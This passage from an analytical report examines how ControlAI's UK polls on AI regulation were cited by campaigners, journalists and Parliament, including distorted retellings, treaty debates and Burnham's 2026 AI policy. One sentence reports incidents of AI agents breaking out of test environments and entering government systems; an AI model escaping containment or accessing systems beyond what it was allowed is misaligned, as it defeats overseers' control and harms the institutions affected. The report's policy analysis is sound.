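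## How were the results used by campaigners, the press and Parliament?

ControlAI released each of its two UK polls shortly before an international AI summit, and both attracted press coverage. Between the two summits, it used the 2023 results in its campaign against deepfakes. Its later campaign in Parliament has gathered signatures quickly, but nobody mentioned the polls in three debates on AI safety in December 2025 and January 2026.

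### The Bletchley Park summit

ControlAI published the first results a week before the summit, in a post that directed readers to coverage in the i newspaper. It was also campaigning in London at the time. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), which was running a small billboard campaign there calling for a pause on AI scaling, told its supporters that ControlAI's campaign was bigger.

In its post, ControlAI called the majorities a "mandate" for regulation at home and abroad. The word suggests an instruction from voters, but respondents had only reacted to proposals YouGov put to them. At the summit, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks. The UK also set up AISI, but the summit didn't produce the treaty ControlAI wanted or any limit on scaling.

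### From a deepfake ban to regulating the technology

On its deepfake campaign page, ControlAI described support in the UK, France, Italy and Spain for banning or severely regulating deepfakes as "near universal", which overstates figures between 74% and 86%. It invited readers to help ban deepfakes, but ended with a broader demand that governments regulate the technology itself and not just the people who use it.

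ControlAI pointed out that malicious people use AI companies' technology to make deepfakes, and that 69% of the UK public wanted the government to regulate state-of-the-art AI. It argued that such regulation would both make deepfakes much harder to produce and reduce the risk of human extinction.

Policing the companies that build the models may be easier than policing deepfake makers, who are numerous and often anonymous. But many deepfake tools are small image models that run on a home computer, and rules for state-of-the-art AI would not cover them.

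The polls support a ban on non-consensual deepfakes more directly than they support the demand, as ControlAI published no question about how to enforce a ban. Its finding that 71% wanted rules on how companies create AI models is more relevant than the 69%. The same people were asked about the deepfake ban, so at least 57% must have supported both the rules and the ban. But they may have had separate reasons for each, and nobody asked whether they would accept limits on general AI models to stop deepfakes.

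British law has mostly targeted the people who make and share deepfakes. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share an intimate deepfake without consent, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create one or ask for one. These offences are narrower than the ban in the poll because they cover only intimate images. They would not cover a fake video of a politician announcing a policy, though it might break other laws.

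The government has also targeted some AI tools. In a Commons debate on 10 December 2025, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan described a new offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, 2025, reproduced from Hansard, the official record). The offence regulates the technology, but only models adapted for a criminal purpose. In the same debate, the independent MP Shockat Adam said the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, was addressing deepfake pornography.

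### TIME and the Paris summit

TIME had the second poll exclusively and published it on 6 February 2025, days before political leaders and technology executives met in Paris for another AI summit. The headline was about the public wanting stricter rules than the government, which fits nearly every result in the poll. But the page title, "Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI", referred to one of the least popular proposals.

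Perrigo contrasted the results with Prime Minister Keir Starmer's plans to use AI for economic growth. Miotti told Perrigo that the government was sidelining its promises "for the shiny attraction of growth", and that the public wanted it to keep them.

ControlAI released its three-paragraph *Campaign Statement* with the poll, signed by 16 lawmakers from both main parties. The *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security". It urges the UK to deliver the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful systems.

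The statement doesn't ask for a ban, so a politician who wanted only compulsory safety tests could sign it. The signatures therefore don't measure support for a ban, and neither does the poll finding that 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe.

### How the results changed in retelling

Campaigners and journalists often made the results sound stronger or broader than they were. The table compares some of their versions with the results as ControlAI or TIME first reported them. It includes BGR's *Brits want to ban ‘smarter-than-human’ AI* (2025), a technology columnist's response.

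| Source | Result | Retelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign for AI Safety | 74% want policy to stop AI from rapidly becoming superhuman | 74% think it crucial to stop AI from exceeding human capabilities |
| PauseAI | 60% support a treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI | "Over 60%" support a global ban on superintelligence |
| ControlAI, 2023 post | 86% support a ban on non-consensual deepfakes | 86% support a ban on deepfakes |
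| ControlAI, deepfake page | 12% trust technology CEOs on AI | 12% trust AI companies |
| Perrigo | 87% want developers to prove safety before release | The "vast majority" are worried about the safety of new AI |
| BGR | 60% want to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | The "vast majority" want tougher rules, including this ban |

The most serious change was dropping "rapidly". Someone could want to prevent a sudden jump to superhuman AI but accept gradual progress towards it. The published figures were 74% for preventing a rapid jump and 60% for preventing superhuman AI altogether. PauseAI kept this distinction when it reported the 74%.

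Leaving out "non-consensual" also matters, because a ban on all deepfakes would stop a film studio from recreating an actor who had agreed to it. ControlAI left the word out of its opening summary but described the ban correctly further down.

The other changes probably mattered less. People can distrust a chief executive without distrusting the whole company, but the American poll on trust in AI companies, described in the previous section, had a similarly low result. "Over 60%" is a small exaggeration. Perrigo's "worried" is a guess about why people wanted the law, since none of the published questions measured worry. He also wrote that the results reflected growing anxiety, but support for preventing or banning superhuman AI had not risen since 2023.

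By July 2026, some coverage no longer included the poll figures. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, a Fortune article about ControlAI's campaign, Ahmed (2026) described public support only as high.

### Would a ban be futile?

Chris Smith, the BGR columnist who called a British ban futile, expected an international ban to fail too, because governments would fund secret projects and independent developers might build superintelligence cheaply or even by accident. He cited researchers who spent less than $50 training a model that he considered as good as OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time. But they used existing AI to train it, which suggests that copying a leading model is cheap, not that building the first one is.

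In response, ControlAI proposes combining narrow domestic rules with a prohibition by international agreement. The British rules would not restrict specialised AI, so the country would keep most of the benefits, and a treaty would stop other countries from going ahead. Smith's point about Britain acting alone therefore applies only to the 2025 question, because the 2023 question was apparently about a treaty.

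On 29 January 2026, the House of Lords debated whether a treaty could work. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), the Labour peer Lord Hunt pointed out that over 98% of countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, added that countries had agreed to protect the ozone layer during the Cold War. Lord Markham, a Conservative, replied that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though making them requires huge, visible facilities, and that superintelligence would be far easier to hide. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, said a moratorium would be unenforceable.

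In a debate on 8 January, another Conservative, Lord Goldsmith, had partly answered the problem of hidden AI development (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The most advanced AI needs chips that only a few machines can make, and companies install these chips in enormous data centres, which governments could monitor. This argument is strong as long as the best AI needs so much hardware, but it gets weaker as training requires less. In any case, British polls can't show whether other governments would obey a treaty.

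### The campaign in Parliament

More than 100 politicians supported the campaign statement by December 2025, and 125 did by 5 May 2026. Both totals include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who made up 32 of the 125. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of MPs had signed. The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds.

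As with the polls, people have described this support in different ways, and supporters evidently have different policies in mind. Clement-Jones told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, and listed a ban on superintelligence and a licensing regime among its proposals. Ahmed wrote that over 125 lawmakers wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. Baroness Berger, who is leading that effort with ControlAI, told him that success would also mean heavy investment in British AI.

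Hansard contains little evidence that the polls influenced the arguments made in Parliament. Nobody cited them in the Commons debate of December 2025 or the two Lords debates of January 2026. Dodds appealed to public opinion by citing instead a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it. Adam cited American support for a Californian AI bill. In June 2026, in a debate on an AI regulation bill published by Westminster Brief, Lord Holmes quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that government policy was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

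The speakers in the Lords relied mostly on warnings from experts, AI executives and the head of MI5. The surveys they quoted were of AI researchers and engineering employers, not ControlAI's polls, even though several speakers had worked with ControlAI. Lord Fairfax thanked it for help with his speech, Baroness Ritchie mentioned its briefings, and Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it for its support. The speakers may have left out the polls because they thought a campaigner's poll would be easy to dismiss, or because ControlAI emphasised expert warnings in its briefings, as it does in the campaign statement. Politicians could still have used the polls in private or in other debates.

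ControlAI also gave the Prime Minister's office a draft of its "surgical" bill and says it advised on an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and campaign supporter, drafted the amendment, and a cross-party group of MPs tabled it on 18 March 2026. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It would also require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

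The amendment had 11 co-sponsors from three parties, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. The fact that it was tabled does not show that a majority of MPs would vote for it.

### Polls or meetings?

lgonza and a co-author wrote the most detailed account of how ControlAI won its supporters. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, took much of their data from ControlAI and let it comment on their draft. They credit direct meetings for the support. About three full-time staff held more than 160, and about 48.5% of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

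That is a high rate, but politicians who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic, and there was no comparison group. Meetings also can't explain every signature. Even if all 160 were with different politicians who had yet to sign, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so people must have signed without a meeting or before it started. ControlAI's UK subscribers also sent over 10,000 emails, but lgonza and the co-author estimate that these led to only 5 to 10 signatures.

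The polls may have helped persuade the others, or made politicians more willing to meet ControlAI, but there is no direct evidence of either. The two authors don't mention the polls among the campaign's methods. They do list a YouGov poll showing 61% support for an EU referendum as an advantage of the People's Pledge, which began campaigning for that referendum in 2011. ControlAI had similar support, with 60% backing its treaty more than a year before it began approaching politicians, but the authors write that it started with little public pressure behind it. They may be right, since people can agree with a proposal in a survey without raising it with their MP.

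ControlAI has had much less access to ministers than the AI industry and its allies. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### British policy at the end of 2026

The government still hasn't introduced the AI bill that Labour promised in 2024. In the January debates, ministers said existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Lord Leong, replying for the government on 8 January, doubted that one bill could cover everything. His argument works better against a comprehensive law than against ControlAI's narrow one. Clement-Jones objected that regulating use would come too late for superintelligence, because humans might already have lost control of it by then.

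On 28 September, ministers repeated their position in reply to a question Goldsmith had tabled on 11 September about international regulation of superintelligence (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But there were signs that the position might change. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) had written to a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

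In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified gaps in the law that overlap heavily with the topics in the 2025 questionnaire. They include safety evidence before release, containment of AI systems, liability, and legal powers to inspect models. One of the committee's 11 members, Chris Bloore, supports ControlAI's campaign, but the committee also had recent incidents to respond to, in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

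Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in the summer of 2026, has gone further than Starmer in talking about loss of control over AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his position, taken on 30 November, that humans must always keep control of AI and that the world is nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without them. He wants the G20 group of major economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

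Burnham's plan falls well short of ControlAI's. He warned about AI that improves itself, which 63% of respondents wanted to ban in 2025, but he didn't propose a ban on it or on superintelligence. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but he announced no new powers to compel them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not yet passed, would tighten security rules for essential services and data centres, but his office's summary of it mentions no power to shut down AI.

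He based his warning on a letter from AISI and conversations with the heads of AI companies, and cited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions as a reason to strengthen defences at home. These are more obvious causes of his change of emphasis than polls from 2023 and 2025.

According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the G20 summit in Manchester is due in November 2027. If ministers wait for the summit, a British AI law is unlikely before 2028.
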